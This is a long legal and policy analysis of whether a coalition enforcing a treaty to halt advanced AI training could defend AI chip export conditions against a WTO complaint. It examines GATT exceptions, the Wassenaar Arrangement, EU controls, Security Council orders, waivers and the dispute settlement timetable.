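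Giving Taiwan its own route into the system would help the coalition defend a membership condition, because the coalition would no longer be supplying an outsider based on inspections alone. Without that route, the coalition could argue that refusing to supply Taiwan would serve no purpose because Taiwan cannot join, whereas refusing Country Z might persuade it to sign. But that argument is about recruitment, and the opening clause would require the exporter to show how treating the two differently protects life.

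Taiwan's position would be even stranger if Country Z brought its complaint against Taiwan as the exporter, because Taiwan would be refusing a customer for not belonging to a treaty that Taiwan itself had not joined. Taiwan could defend a safeguards condition without that inconsistency, since it would be asking Country Z to accept the same inspections that Taiwan had accepted.

The table gives the likely result under Article XX for AI chips, except in the last row. It assumes that the exporter can show a real danger to life, observes the same limits at home and gives outsiders a fair hearing.

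| Condition | Main difficulty | Would Article XX excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Military-use condition | Explaining how military use threatens life when similar civilian use does not | Uncertain; low confidence |
| Safeguards condition | Accepting other methods that work equally well | Likely; medium confidence |
| Membership condition that exempts outsiders with equivalent safeguards | Judging equivalence fairly | Likely; medium confidence |
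| Membership condition without that exemption | Refusing countries that offer equal protection | Unlikely; medium confidence |
| Any of these conditions applied to ordinary phone and laptop chips | Milder controls would address most of the danger | Very unlikely; medium confidence |

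## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the limits of consensus

A halt coalition could build its export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states already keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, including some chips, advanced computers and lithography machines. If the coalition could get the other AI chips it wants to control added to those lists, an exporting state could tell a WTO panel that it was applying an international standard rather than a rule that the treaty's members had written for themselves.

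### Shared lists, separate licences

The arrangement replaced COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War committee on export controls. COCOM had 17 members and closed on 31 March 1994, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI. The new body's 33 founders included Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had been COCOM's main target. They agreed to create it at a meeting in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1995, and it began work in 1996. India, the newest member, joined in December 2017. China and Taiwan are not members.

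Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain a Munitions List with 22 categories of military equipment and a dual-use list with more than 1,000 items, according to a chapter its secretariat wrote for a WTO book. Every member agrees to control exports of everything on both lists, but decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

Members also exchange information about refused sales. Under the Initial Elements, the founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), a government that refuses to sell sensitive dual-use goods to a country outside the group tells the other members within 60 days. The others may still make the sale, but a member that approves essentially the same transaction within three years must report that too, so the group learns when one member undercuts another's refusal.

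Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can demand little of one another, as a sale by the Dutch company ASML shows. In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker ordered one of its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which were on the dual-use list. The United States could not block a Dutch licence through the arrangement and reportedly lobbied the Dutch government instead, according to The Star's 2026 newspaper report *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

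The secretariat calls members' decisions "politically binding", which means that governments have promised to follow them but no tribunal can enforce the promise. An exporting country therefore could not tell a WTO panel that the arrangement obliged it to refuse Country Z's order; at most, it had promised to require a licence.

### A civilian order under the founding terms

Paragraph 4 of the Initial Elements provides that the arrangement will not target "any state or group of states" and "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". Country Z's order for hospital software, weather forecasts and translation looks like a genuine civil transaction. A member that refused it only because Country Z had not signed the halt treaty would be breaking that promise. The countries outside the treaty would also be a "group of states", even if any of them could leave the group by signing.

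The Wassenaar Arrangement does treat non-members differently, as the coalition could point out, but the difference is about reporting. A US Commerce Department page states that the arrangement "considers exports to non-members only". Members tell one another about certain sales and refusals to non-members, and the rules were written on the assumption that many such sales go ahead. The founding document does not make a buyer's non-membership a reason to refuse a sale. Such a rule would be odd, because one criterion for admission is whether a state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, and many ordinary importers do not.

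The arrangement's purpose is a further obstacle. Its members want to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and to keep sensitive goods from armed forces whose conduct causes serious concern. That purpose could cover a superintelligence under military control, but would much less easily cover a civilian laboratory that lost control of one. Members could broaden the purpose only by consensus.

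| Condition | Fit with the founding document | Consistent with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Military-use condition | Members already cooperate to keep dual-use goods from military users of concern | Very likely; high confidence |
| Safeguards condition | Monitoring can confirm that a civilian purchase is genuine, if ordinary buyers can meet the terms | Likely; medium confidence |
| Membership condition | Stops genuine civilian purchases and singles out a group of states | Unlikely; medium confidence |

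Country Z could not sue over these terms, because they are not WTO obligations. But it could cite them when a panel considers whether an exporter acted in good faith, since the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have endorsed them.

### How an item reaches the lists

To add an item to the control lists, a member first submits a proposal. The Experts Group then discusses the technical details, and members consider questions including whether buyers could get the item from countries outside the arrangement and whether governments could control it effectively. The proposal then goes to the Plenary, where representatives of all 42 states normally meet once a year, in December. If the Plenary agrees, each government changes its own export rules. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the 2024 plenary, estimates that the process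 can take up to three years.

All Wassenaar decisions require consensus. If the United States proposed listing every chip at least as powerful as an H100, and 41 governments agreed but Russia objected, the proposal would fail, and the next regular plenary would be a year away. The 41 could still control those chips under their own laws, but they could not call these Wassenaar controls. One member can also block the removal of an entry that every other member considers obsolete.

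The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document makes no exception to its consensus rule. That is hard to reconcile with NTI's claim that members, unlike those of COCOM, cannot veto list revisions. Members do lack a veto over another government's licensing decisions.

The coalition would have particular trouble listing the ordinary 28-nanometre processors that the draft agreement also restricts. Members can narrow or remove an entry when the item becomes widely available, and phone processors are about as widely available as any technology. Even without a Russian objection, many members would probably doubt that such a control could work.

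### What Russia has blocked

Russia has used its veto against list updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so information about this became public slowly. In January 2024, the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* cited reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. By the December 2024 plenary, some governments were applying their own controls on quantum computing because members had failed to agree on shared ones, according to NTI.

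In a September 2025 memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission more directly blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the export control groups had made in 2024. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the control lists, which led the EU and a growing number of states to adopt those controls themselves.

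Russia has not blocked every proposal. Members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, and updated the controls on intrusion software in 2024. Russia seems to use its veto mainly against controls on emerging technologies, which are also the technologies a halt coalition would care about.

Russia has also kept out new members. It had been obstructing admissions "for some time", according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in a Radio Free Europe report in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Montenegro, a NATO member, began its bid about ten years earlier and says it has met all the formal conditions. Albania's application is also stuck, though the European Commission has not named the state responsible.

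The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 did not end the deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but mentions no new controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members only "reviewed the progress" of pending applications. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

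Other export control groups that work by consensus have had similar trouble. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reports that the Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair.

### American controls for partners with matching rules

The United States responded by coordinating with a smaller group. On 6 September 2024 it began requiring licences worldwide for certain quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing technologies. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes the rule as a framework for "plurilateral" controls, which some governments adopt together outside a multilateral body. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said the controls resulted from extensive discussions with foreign partners.

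The framework relies on a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country has put equivalent controls on an item, American companies may ship that item there without applying for an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a table of eligible countries and items, and on 17 September it added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). CSIS counted eleven eligible countries and 24 technologies by late 2024, though not every country qualified for every technology.

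This exception has the weakness under GATT Article I that the *Canada – Autos* panel identified, because it makes an export advantage depend on the conduct of the buyer's country. The United States would have to defend it under GATT's security exception. Still, eligibility depends on what a country controls rather than which agreement it has signed. A government that copied the American rules could in principle qualify without joining any agreement, although Washington would decide whether the copy was good enough.

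A halt coalition could borrow this design by exempting any country that had equivalent chip controls and accepted equivalent monitoring. Country Z could then obtain its chips by meeting those terms, and the exporter would have to defend a condition based on safeguards rather than membership.

### The European list of September 2025

In its 2024 white paper, the European Commission explained that the EU had almost no power to adopt uniform export controls beyond those agreed in the multilateral groups. A Russian veto in Vienna therefore kept items off the EU's common list as well. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and others filled the gap with national lists, but these differed. Because goods move freely within the EU, a company could send a machine from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there.

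In May 2024 EU ministers called for a new law that would let them adopt controls blocked at Wassenaar (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024). In the end the Commission used its power under the existing regulation to update the common list in line with commitments that member states had accepted as members of the export control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although one of the 27, Cyprus, is not a member.

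The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. For the first time, the list included items that the multilateral groups had not agreed on. These appear in a separate "500 series", which covers lithography and etching equipment for making chips, advanced computing circuits, and quantum computers. Britain arranged to bring in similar entries on 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

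A second update followed a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update added chips with "one or more digital processing units", which could include AI chips, depending on the technical thresholds. The update also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment. The new list came into force on 20 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

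The European Commission wants to continue this practice, and its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) proposed extending its power to amend the list for another five years. But a commitment that governments make "as members" of a group is not a decision of the group. The Commission's memorandum acknowledges that the arrangement had not yet added these items to its own list. Country Z would cite that admission if a Dutch exporter presented the 500 series as a Wassenaar standard.

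### China outside the arrangement

China would help lead the halt coalition, but it is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China has never applied to join. It held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008, and still attends briefings.

Members have long disagreed about China. William Reinsch, who later co-wrote the CSIS analysis, was in charge of American export controls in April 2000, when he told a Senate hearing that some members did not see China as a target and wanted it to join. He thought China first had to make progress on international norms for arms sales. China also has reason to expect a refusal, because it applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and did not get in.

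China is not a member of the arrangement but has cited its terms in its own favour. In 2022 its foreign ministry complained that some countries were cutting China off from semiconductors and other technologies. It quoted the arrangement's promise not to impede civilian transactions and warned against remodelling the existing groups "into a new COCOM". If China later refused chips to Country Z under a halt treaty, Country Z could make almost the same complaint against China.

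Chinese membership would make the lists much stronger evidence of what is militarily sensitive, because China and the United States would then have agreed on them. It would also bring in a major producer of chips and quantum components, whose exports could otherwise make a control pointless. But China would gain a veto, and all 42 members would have to agree to admit it. The American, Japanese and Russian governments might object.

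Taiwan is also outside the arrangement. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have nevertheless adopted controls similar to those on the Wassenaar lists. The arrangement encourages this through technical briefings. Its members have thus spent decades asking outsiders to follow a standard without joining, which is what Country Z would be offering to do.

### What a listing would prove to a panel

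Even a full Wassenaar listing of AI chips would not excuse a breach of the GATT, because neither the security exception nor the general exceptions give export control groups special status. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so a refusal would still be the exporting government's own act, which it would have to justify.

A listing would be useful evidence under the military-supply heading of Article XXI because it would show that 42 governments, including rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, regarded the chips as militarily sensitive. Members do apply that test to some extent. In 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights because they no longer saw any military significance in them. A panel would have little reason to suspect an exporter of inventing a concern that so many states had written down before the dispute began.

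That evidence is about the product, but Country Z's complaint would be about a particular sale. Everything on the dual-use list has civilian uses by definition, and members agreed only to review exports of these goods, not to refuse them. A listing therefore gives good support for requiring a licence and for refusing one where officials have found a likely military user, but almost no support for refusing a sale to a hospital.

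A Wassenaar listing would add even less to the other defences. Members routinely revise the lists every year, so an entry is not evidence of an emergency in international relations. Under the general exceptions, the exporter would have to show that civilian training runs endanger human life, which a finding of military sensitivity does not establish.

Controls adopted by a smaller group carry less weight, but how much less depends on why the other governments stayed out. Russian forces are using Western electronics in a war, so if Russia blocks a control that would hurt its own supply, its objection is weak evidence that the item is harmless. A panel could reasonably give considerable weight to a control that the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan all agreed on after years of technical discussion.

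Country Z would answer that these governments are allies with their own chip industries, and that some of them want to keep a technological lead. It would also point out that the discussions were confidential, so the exporter could not easily show the panel Russia's reasons or its own. This answer becomes stronger as more of the list consists of items that only one alliance controls. A control that the United States adopted alone would be evidence of little beyond the American government's view.

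### A successor without Russia

American and European officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" since January 2024. According to CSIS, members could not simply expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any decision would need Russia's consent. They could instead found a new body, or keep the arrangement and extend the system of matching controls and licence exceptions. CSIS reports that experts see the licence exceptions as the most practical course. SIPRI found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle the existing groups.

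A new body could list chips and equipment in months instead of years, and its members could share intelligence they would never show to Russia. Leaving Russia out would do little to weaken controls on AI chips, because a handful of governments could stop most of the supply, as long as Taiwan and the Netherlands were among them.

The loss would grow if other states also left, and CSIS warns that excluding Russia could produce such a "minus several". It counts the participation of India and Turkey among the arrangement's strengths. Many countries also refer to the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, so dissolving the arrangement could leave gaps in controls on missiles and explosives that are unrelated to AI. European governments worry that a new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it.

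A group aimed at China would be useless to a halt coalition that China helps to lead. The coalition would need a different membership, one that includes China and the United States and perhaps excludes Russia. That membership would answer the charge that the controls serve one alliance, and would be better evidence of a shared danger than anything the Western allies could offer on their own. But the new body would start without the control lists, habits and trust that Wassenaar members have built up since 1996.

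It would also have to decide what happens when its members disagree. Under Wassenaar, an item stays off the control list if members deadlock, and companies may keep selling it unless their own government objects. The draft halt agreement reverses this for chipmaking equipment. Even a sale between parties needs consensus in the Executive Council, so a single objection would block it. This prevents a member like Russia from weakening the halt by blocking controls, but an exporting country would have to explain to a WTO panel why a disagreement between Washington and Beijing was a security reason to refuse any buyer a machine.

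The coalition could keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by leaving the Wassenaar lists alone, publishing its own list of AI chips and equipment, and letting any country qualify by adopting matching controls and accepting inspections. Russia could not veto such a list and would find it hard to complain of exclusion. A body that excluded Russia by name would invite a WTO complaint from Russia, which has already won the leading case on the security exception.

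## Security Council orders, WTO waivers and agreed interpretations

Whoever draws up a list of controlled chips, every exporting country would still have to defend its export refusals before a WTO panel. Governments could instead try to authorise the chip condition before anyone files a complaint, and they have four ways to do so.

| Route | Who decides | Votes needed | What it could cover | Main weakness |
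|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council decision | The Council's 15 members | Nine, with no veto | Whatever the Council orders states to do | Five governments can each block it |
| WTO waiver | WTO members | Three-quarters of all members; in practice, consensus | Named obligations, for a limited time | Outsiders vote too |
| Agreed interpretation of Article XXI | WTO members | Three-quarters of all members; in practice, consensus | Security measures by any member | It may not amend the text in disguise |
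| Clause in the halt treaty | The treaty's parties | Each party's consent | Complaints between parties | Outsiders keep their rights |

### An order from the Security Council

Article XXI(c) protects only action a member takes "in pursuance of its obligations" under the UN Charter to keep the peace. Article 25 of the Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

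If the Security Council ordered all states to refuse AI chips to countries outside the halt treaty, an exporter that refused to sell them to Country Z would be doing what the UN Charter required. It would not have to show an emergency or a military buyer, so a WTO panel would mainly have to check that the Council's order covered the refusal. The Council would first have to find a threat to peace, but it has wide discretion to do so, and a panel would be very unlikely to question its finding.

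No panel has applied paragraph (c). According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, members have invoked Article XXI only for emergencies in international relations. The closest authority is a 1992 case at the International Court of Justice, in which Libya asked the court to protect the right it claimed, under a treaty on aviation sabotage, to try two Lockerbie bombing suspects itself. The court refused because the Council had ordered Libya to hand the suspects over, and that decision appeared to prevail over the treaty under Article 103.

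A Security Council recommendation would probably not protect the exporter, because it does not oblige states to act. A resolution's wording usually shows whether it is binding. "Decides that all states shall" normally creates an obligation, while "urges" or "encourages" does not.

The law is less clear if the Council only authorises states to refuse chips. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that a Council authorisation let British forces in Iraq detain a man despite the European Convention on Human Rights. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because the Council had not required the detention. An exporter would therefore be safer with an order than with an authorisation. Even a recommendation would be useful evidence under the emergency heading, since the transit panel relied on a General Assembly resolution as evidence.

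### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Council usually imposes trade restrictions on a named country, but in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, it addressed a general danger. Investigators had recently exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, and governments feared that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council called the spread of these weapons a threat to peace. It required every state to outlaw their acquisition by private groups and to control exports of related materials, including by checking end users.

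The Security Council set no end date for the duties in Resolution 1540, so a similar order on AI could cover a danger that lasts for decades, which the emergency heading probably could not.

A close copy of Resolution 1540 would not protect a membership condition, however. The resolution leaves each state to design its own export controls and does not require it to refuse exports to any particular country. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have the same duties under the resolution as other states. If the Council required only "effective controls" on AI chips, Country Z would argue that the exporter could have complied by sending inspectors, and that refusing the chips was its own choice. Such a resolution would give good support to a military-use condition or a safeguards condition. To protect a membership condition, the Council would have to explicitly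 order states to refuse chips to non-parties.

Many governments would resist an order like that. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 in 2004 but objected to the Council's 15 members legislating for the whole world. Country Z would have a stronger objection, since the Council would be penalising it for staying out of a treaty it was free to decline.

### The remaining vetoes

A decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the United States and China both led the halt, only Britain, France and Russia would be left as possible vetoes. The coalition would worry most about Russia. If Russia stayed outside the treaty, it would be voting on its own chip supply, and the Charter does not require it to abstain from a vote on binding measures of this kind.

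Even if all five permanent members joined the treaty, they would need the votes of four of the ten elected members to adopt the order. Seven elected members could therefore defeat it by abstaining.

The veto would also make an order hard to repeal. If the Council set no expiry date, the United States or China could single-handedly keep the chip ban in force, even after most governments wanted it lifted. The coalition might welcome this, but elected members would have a good reason to insist on an expiry date.

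Taiwan is a separate problem because it is not a UN member. It has no obligations of its own under the Charter, so the wording of Article XXI(c) doesn't fit it. If Country Z brought its complaint against Taiwan, Taiwan would have to argue that an order addressed to "all states" covered it too. Beijing would say that the order reached Taiwan as part of China, but Taipei would not want to make that argument. The United States could partly fill the gap by applying its own controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

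### The waiver for conflict diamonds

WTO members have already waived their rules to allow a ban on trade with countries outside a scheme. In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons with rough diamonds. The Security Council banned imports of diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, unless the country's government had certified them. Article XXI(c) would have covered these bans, because the Council had ordered them. But smugglers could evade the bans by passing the stones off as coming from somewhere else.

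Governments, diamond companies and campaigners therefore designed the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme, a worldwide system that began in 2003. Participants certify every shipment of rough diamonds and may trade them only with other participants. A country outside the scheme loses this trade even if it has never had a rebel army. The Security Council supported the scheme in January 2003 but did not order anyone to apply it.

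The jewellery trade magazine JCK reported that governments took the matter to the WTO because a member may not refuse goods from one country that it accepts from another. In May 2003 the General Council, on which all WTO members sit, waived GATT Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1, with effect from that January, for measures necessary to stop trade with non-participants. Country Z would base its complaint on the same three articles. The waiver covered 11 members at first, and others could join by notifying the WTO.

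Members have renewed the waiver several times. The European Commission (2011) described a waiver that covered the EU and 19 other members until the end of 2012. In July 2018, members agreed to extend it to the end of 2024 (WTO, 2020). Governments have also cited the waiver in their reports to the WTO to justify controls on rough diamonds, as in the entries *European Union #229 (v.4)* and *Malaysia #6472 (v.3)* in the WTO's database of trade restrictions.

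### Whether the diamond ban needed a waiver

Some participants thought that the exceptions already covered the ban, since it protected human life and helped to end wars. In the waiver's preamble, members wrote that they were granting it for legal certainty and were not prejudging whether the ban was consistent with WTO rules. The trade scholar Joost Pauwelyn criticised the waiver that year because it suggested that governments needed the WTO's permission to stop a trade that paid for atrocities.

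The case for a waiver was stronger than this criticism suggests. The Kimberley ban covered every non-participant, so it went further than the Council's binding orders, which covered diamonds from particular countries at war. Under the shrimp ruling, a participant would have struggled to justify refusing a diamond of proven, peaceful origin just because the seller's government had not joined. A chip exporter would have the same difficulty justifying a refusal to supply a monitored data centre in Country Z.

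Country Z might present a request for a waiver as an admission that the chip condition was unlawful. The coalition could guard against this by copying the sentence about legal certainty. A failed request would be harder to guard against, because many members would have refused on the record to excuse the condition. A panel could not treat their refusal as a ruling, but Country Z would certainly cite it.

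### A waiver for AI chips

Under Article IX:3 of the WTO Agreement, members may waive an obligation in "exceptional circumstances" if three-quarters of all members vote for the waiver. The WTO has 166 members, so the coalition would need 125 votes, and 42 members could defeat the request by not voting. In practice members try to decide by consensus, which lets any one of them block a decision by objecting at the meeting.

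The diamond waiver was easier to agree to because it had little economic effect on its supporters. The European Commission considered an extension to be of "minimal economic and trade importance" to the EU. A chip waiver would affect almost every economy. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked for a waiver of patent and other intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products. Even during the pandemic, members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower decision.

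The coalition's chances of getting a waiver would depend largely on which condition it asked WTO members to excuse. A country outside the treaty could vote to excuse a safeguards condition and still get chips by admitting inspectors, but if the condition were membership, it would be voting to suspend its own right to complain about losing them. If 60 WTO members had joined the treaty, the coalition would need 65 others to vote for that suspension.

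Taiwan is not a formal participant in the Kimberley Process, but it has met the scheme's requirements and trades under it as Chinese Taipei. WTO members could include Taiwan in a chip waiver through a similar provision.

A waiver would give only temporary and partial protection. Members must set an end date for every waiver and review any that lasts longer than a year. A country harmed by a measure that complies with a waiver may still seek compensation through a non-violation complaint.

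### The American request for an agreed interpretation

An agreed interpretation of the security exception would apply to all members and have no end date. Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement allows three-quarters of members to adopt one, on a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement concerned. Members may not use this power to undermine the separate rules on amendments.

The United States announced in January 2023, soon after it lost the steel and Hong Kong cases, that it would seek an interpretation of Article XXI. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (IELP Blog, 2024) quotes the proposed text that the United States circulated on 11 December 2024. Under that text, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances, such as an emergency, was present. A panel would only note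 that the member had invoked the exception. This would make the exception entirely self-judging, as the United States had argued it was in the transit case.

The United States offered a form of compensation in return. If it refused Country Z's order, Country Z would agree not to challenge the security claim, and the United States would agree not to contest that Country Z had lost a benefit. An arbitrator would value the loss, and Country Z could raise tariffs on American goods by that amount. According to IELP Blog, this answered two earlier worries, that non-violation complaints are hard to win and that their remedy is weak. The blog left open whether Washington was ready for all the arbitrations that its security measures might provoke. A more basic problem for Country Z is that higher tariffs on American goods would not get its hospitals any chips.

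The Trump administration repeated the request on 23 March 2026 in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*. The paper's security section calls litigation over such matters "futile" and does not mention compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the earlier offer still stands.

### Objections to a self-judging exception

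The main legal objection comes from Kho, McNamara and colleagues, who argue in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that the text and drafting history of Article XXI contradict the American reading, so members could adopt it only by amending the article. The United States could answer that the transit panel accepted that the article's grammar could support the American reading, and that the purpose of an interpretation is to choose between possible readings. If three-quarters of members had adopted the interpretation, a panel would probably hesitate to call it invalid.

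Kho and colleagues add that an amendment would need every member's consent, which seems to overstate the requirement. The WTO Agreement requires unanimity for changes to a few provisions, including the most-favoured-nation rule, but Article XXI is not one of them. A change to members' rights under Article XXI would take effect once two-thirds of members had accepted it, but only for the members that had accepted it. Country Z could keep the present text by not accepting the change, which also limits the value of adding a special heading for AI chips. Amendments are also slow. Members adopted one on access to medicines in 2005, and it took effect in 2017.

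Other objections concern how governments would use the exception. Kho and colleagues point out that China could justify export bans on rare earths simply by calling them security measures. They also compare the proposal with the practice of letting members declare themselves developing countries, which the United States has long opposed. The American paper of March 2026 criticizes that practice and also proposes that members judge their own security claims.

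The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues in *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) that the change would create "a zone of immunity" for members with enough geopolitical weight to use it. Small countries could also invoke the exception, but they would be less able to withstand retaliation. This concern applies directly to chips, since Country Z has nothing comparable to withhold.

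If China helped to lead a halt, it would have to reverse its stated position to support a self-judging security exception. In February 2026 it warned the WTO that "abuse of security exceptions" was eroding the trading system, according to Third World Network's *US, EU, China clash over core rules* (2026).

The coalition also has a practical reason to be cautious about a self-judging exception. It would protect even a membership condition from review, but it would also protect an outsider that retaliated by cutting off minerals needed to make chips. The coalition might do better with a narrower interpretation, for example that an "emergency in international relations" can include a danger from uncontrolled AI training that the Security Council has recognised. Panels could then still review whether a particular refusal to trade had a plausible link to that danger.

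### WTO meetings in 2026

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, three days after the American paper appeared. They agreed on neither a declaration nor a work plan for reform, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports. The conference chair sent drafts of both to Geneva for further work.

Members took up the American papers again in July as part of talks on "foundational issues". In August the ambassadors who coordinate the reform talks reported that no member questioned decision-making by consensus, according to Third World Network. The General Council met on 5 and 6 October and took no decisions. Later that month members discussed proposals from the United States, China, Japan, African countries and others, and disagreed about whether to revisit existing rules at all (WTO, 2026). Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects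 of agreement* (2026) says the target is now some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

Members are therefore very unlikely to adopt a self-judging interpretation in the next two years. They could grant a narrow waiver sooner if the United States and China both wanted it, because that wouldn't require settling their wider disputes over reform.

### What the halt treaty can do by itself

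The parties to a halt treaty can give up complaints against one another without anyone else's permission, but they cannot give up an outsider's complaints. The Vienna Convention of 1969 largely codifies the law of treaties. Under it, when two states share an older treaty and only one joins a newer, conflicting one, the older treaty still governs relations between them. Country Z and the exporter are both in the WTO, but only the exporter is in the halt treaty, so WTO rules would still apply between them.

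Two rulings show that the halt treaty would do little to weaken a WTO case brought by a country outside it. In 2006 a WTO panel on European restrictions on genetically modified crops declined to interpret trade rules in light of a biosafety treaty that some members had not joined. In 2015 the Appellate Body let Guatemala challenge Peruvian food duties even though the two governments had signed a trade agreement that allowed Peru to keep them. It found that Guatemala had not clearly promised not to sue. The halt treaty's parties would therefore have to make such a promise explicit.

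They could borrow from the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992, in which Canada, Mexico and the United States agreed that trade duties under certain environmental treaties would prevail over their own trade agreement. A clause for the halt treaty might have four parts:

1. Between parties, this treaty prevails over the WTO agreements where they conflict, and no party will bring a WTO complaint against a measure that this treaty requires.
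2. The parties find that training AI systems above the agreed limits without inspection endangers human life and their essential security interests.
3. A non-party, including a separate customs territory, may buy AI chips on the same terms as a party if it accepts equivalent monitoring and controls. Any refusal must give written reasons and allow an appeal.
4. The parties will support a WTO waiver and a Security Council decision that cover these controls.

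The first part would stop complaints only among governments that had signed. The second would give an exporter a dated statement of its security interest, which it could use as evidence against Country Z but not as a defence in itself. The third would help the exporter's case most, because it would replace the membership condition with a safeguards condition. But the coalition would lose much of the leverage that the 2025 draft is meant to provide, since a country could get its chips without joining.

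The parties might also try to bring the treaty into the WTO as a "plurilateral" agreement, which binds only the members that accept it. The United States favours closed agreements of this kind because withholding their benefits gives other countries a reason to join. But members can add one to the WTO's rules only by consensus, so Country Z could block it. Even if Country Z let the agreement through, it would have no obligations under it unless it also accepted it.

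But Country Z can give up its own claim. An exporter could offer it chips under a separate inspection agreement in which Country Z promises not to bring a WTO complaint about the terms. Country Z would have little reason to reject the offer if the terms were fair, but it would have no reason to make that promise to an exporter that refused to sell it chips.

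## What would follow from a challenge

Suppose Country Z makes no such promise. It files a WTO complaint against an exporter that refused its order because Country Z had not joined the treaty, and a panel finds that no exception excuses the refusal. Country Z still would not have its chips, because no WTO body can order a government to grant a licence or a company to ship goods. At most, the WTO can permit Country Z to raise its own barriers against the exporter's trade.

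### The timetable on paper and in practice

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets a time limit for each stage.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant may request a panel |
| Choosing the panellists | 20 days, after which either side may ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them |
| Panel proceedings | Six months as a rule, and at most nine from the panel's establishment to its report |
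| Adoption of the report | Within 60 days, unless a party appeals |
| Appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most |
| Period to comply | Usually no more than 15 months |
| Arbitration over the size of the retaliation | 60 days after that period ends |

If everyone kept to these limits, Country Z could retaliate about two and a half years after filing. It could ask for a faster procedure, in which the panel aims to report within three months. This procedure is reserved for urgent cases, such as those involving perishable goods. Country Z might argue that chips also lose value quickly, though nobody has tested that argument.

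Security cases have taken much longer. China requested consultations over the American steel tariffs in April 2018, and the panel's members were in place by January 2019, according to METI. The panel should have finished in six months but took almost four years. Its reports came out on 9 December 2022, and USTR (2022) rejected them the same day. The Hong Kong labelling case was faster, with a ruling 22 months after members set up the panel on 22 February 2021, as Third World Network reports. By the time a panel reported on either timetable, Nvidia would have replaced the chip model that Country Z ordered.

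A panel that finds a breach recommends that the exporter bring its measure into line with the agreement. The panel can suggest how, but the exporter chooses the method. The exporter might drop the membership condition or replace it with a safeguards condition, and Country Z could then ask the panel to check whether the new rule complies. The remedy applies only to the future, so the exporter would owe nothing for the sales it had already refused.

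If the exporter did nothing by its deadline, it would have to negotiate with Country Z over compensation. Compensation is voluntary and usually means lower tariffs on other goods. After 20 days without a deal, Country Z could ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to retaliate. Members must grant permission unless everyone present, including Country Z, opposes it.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

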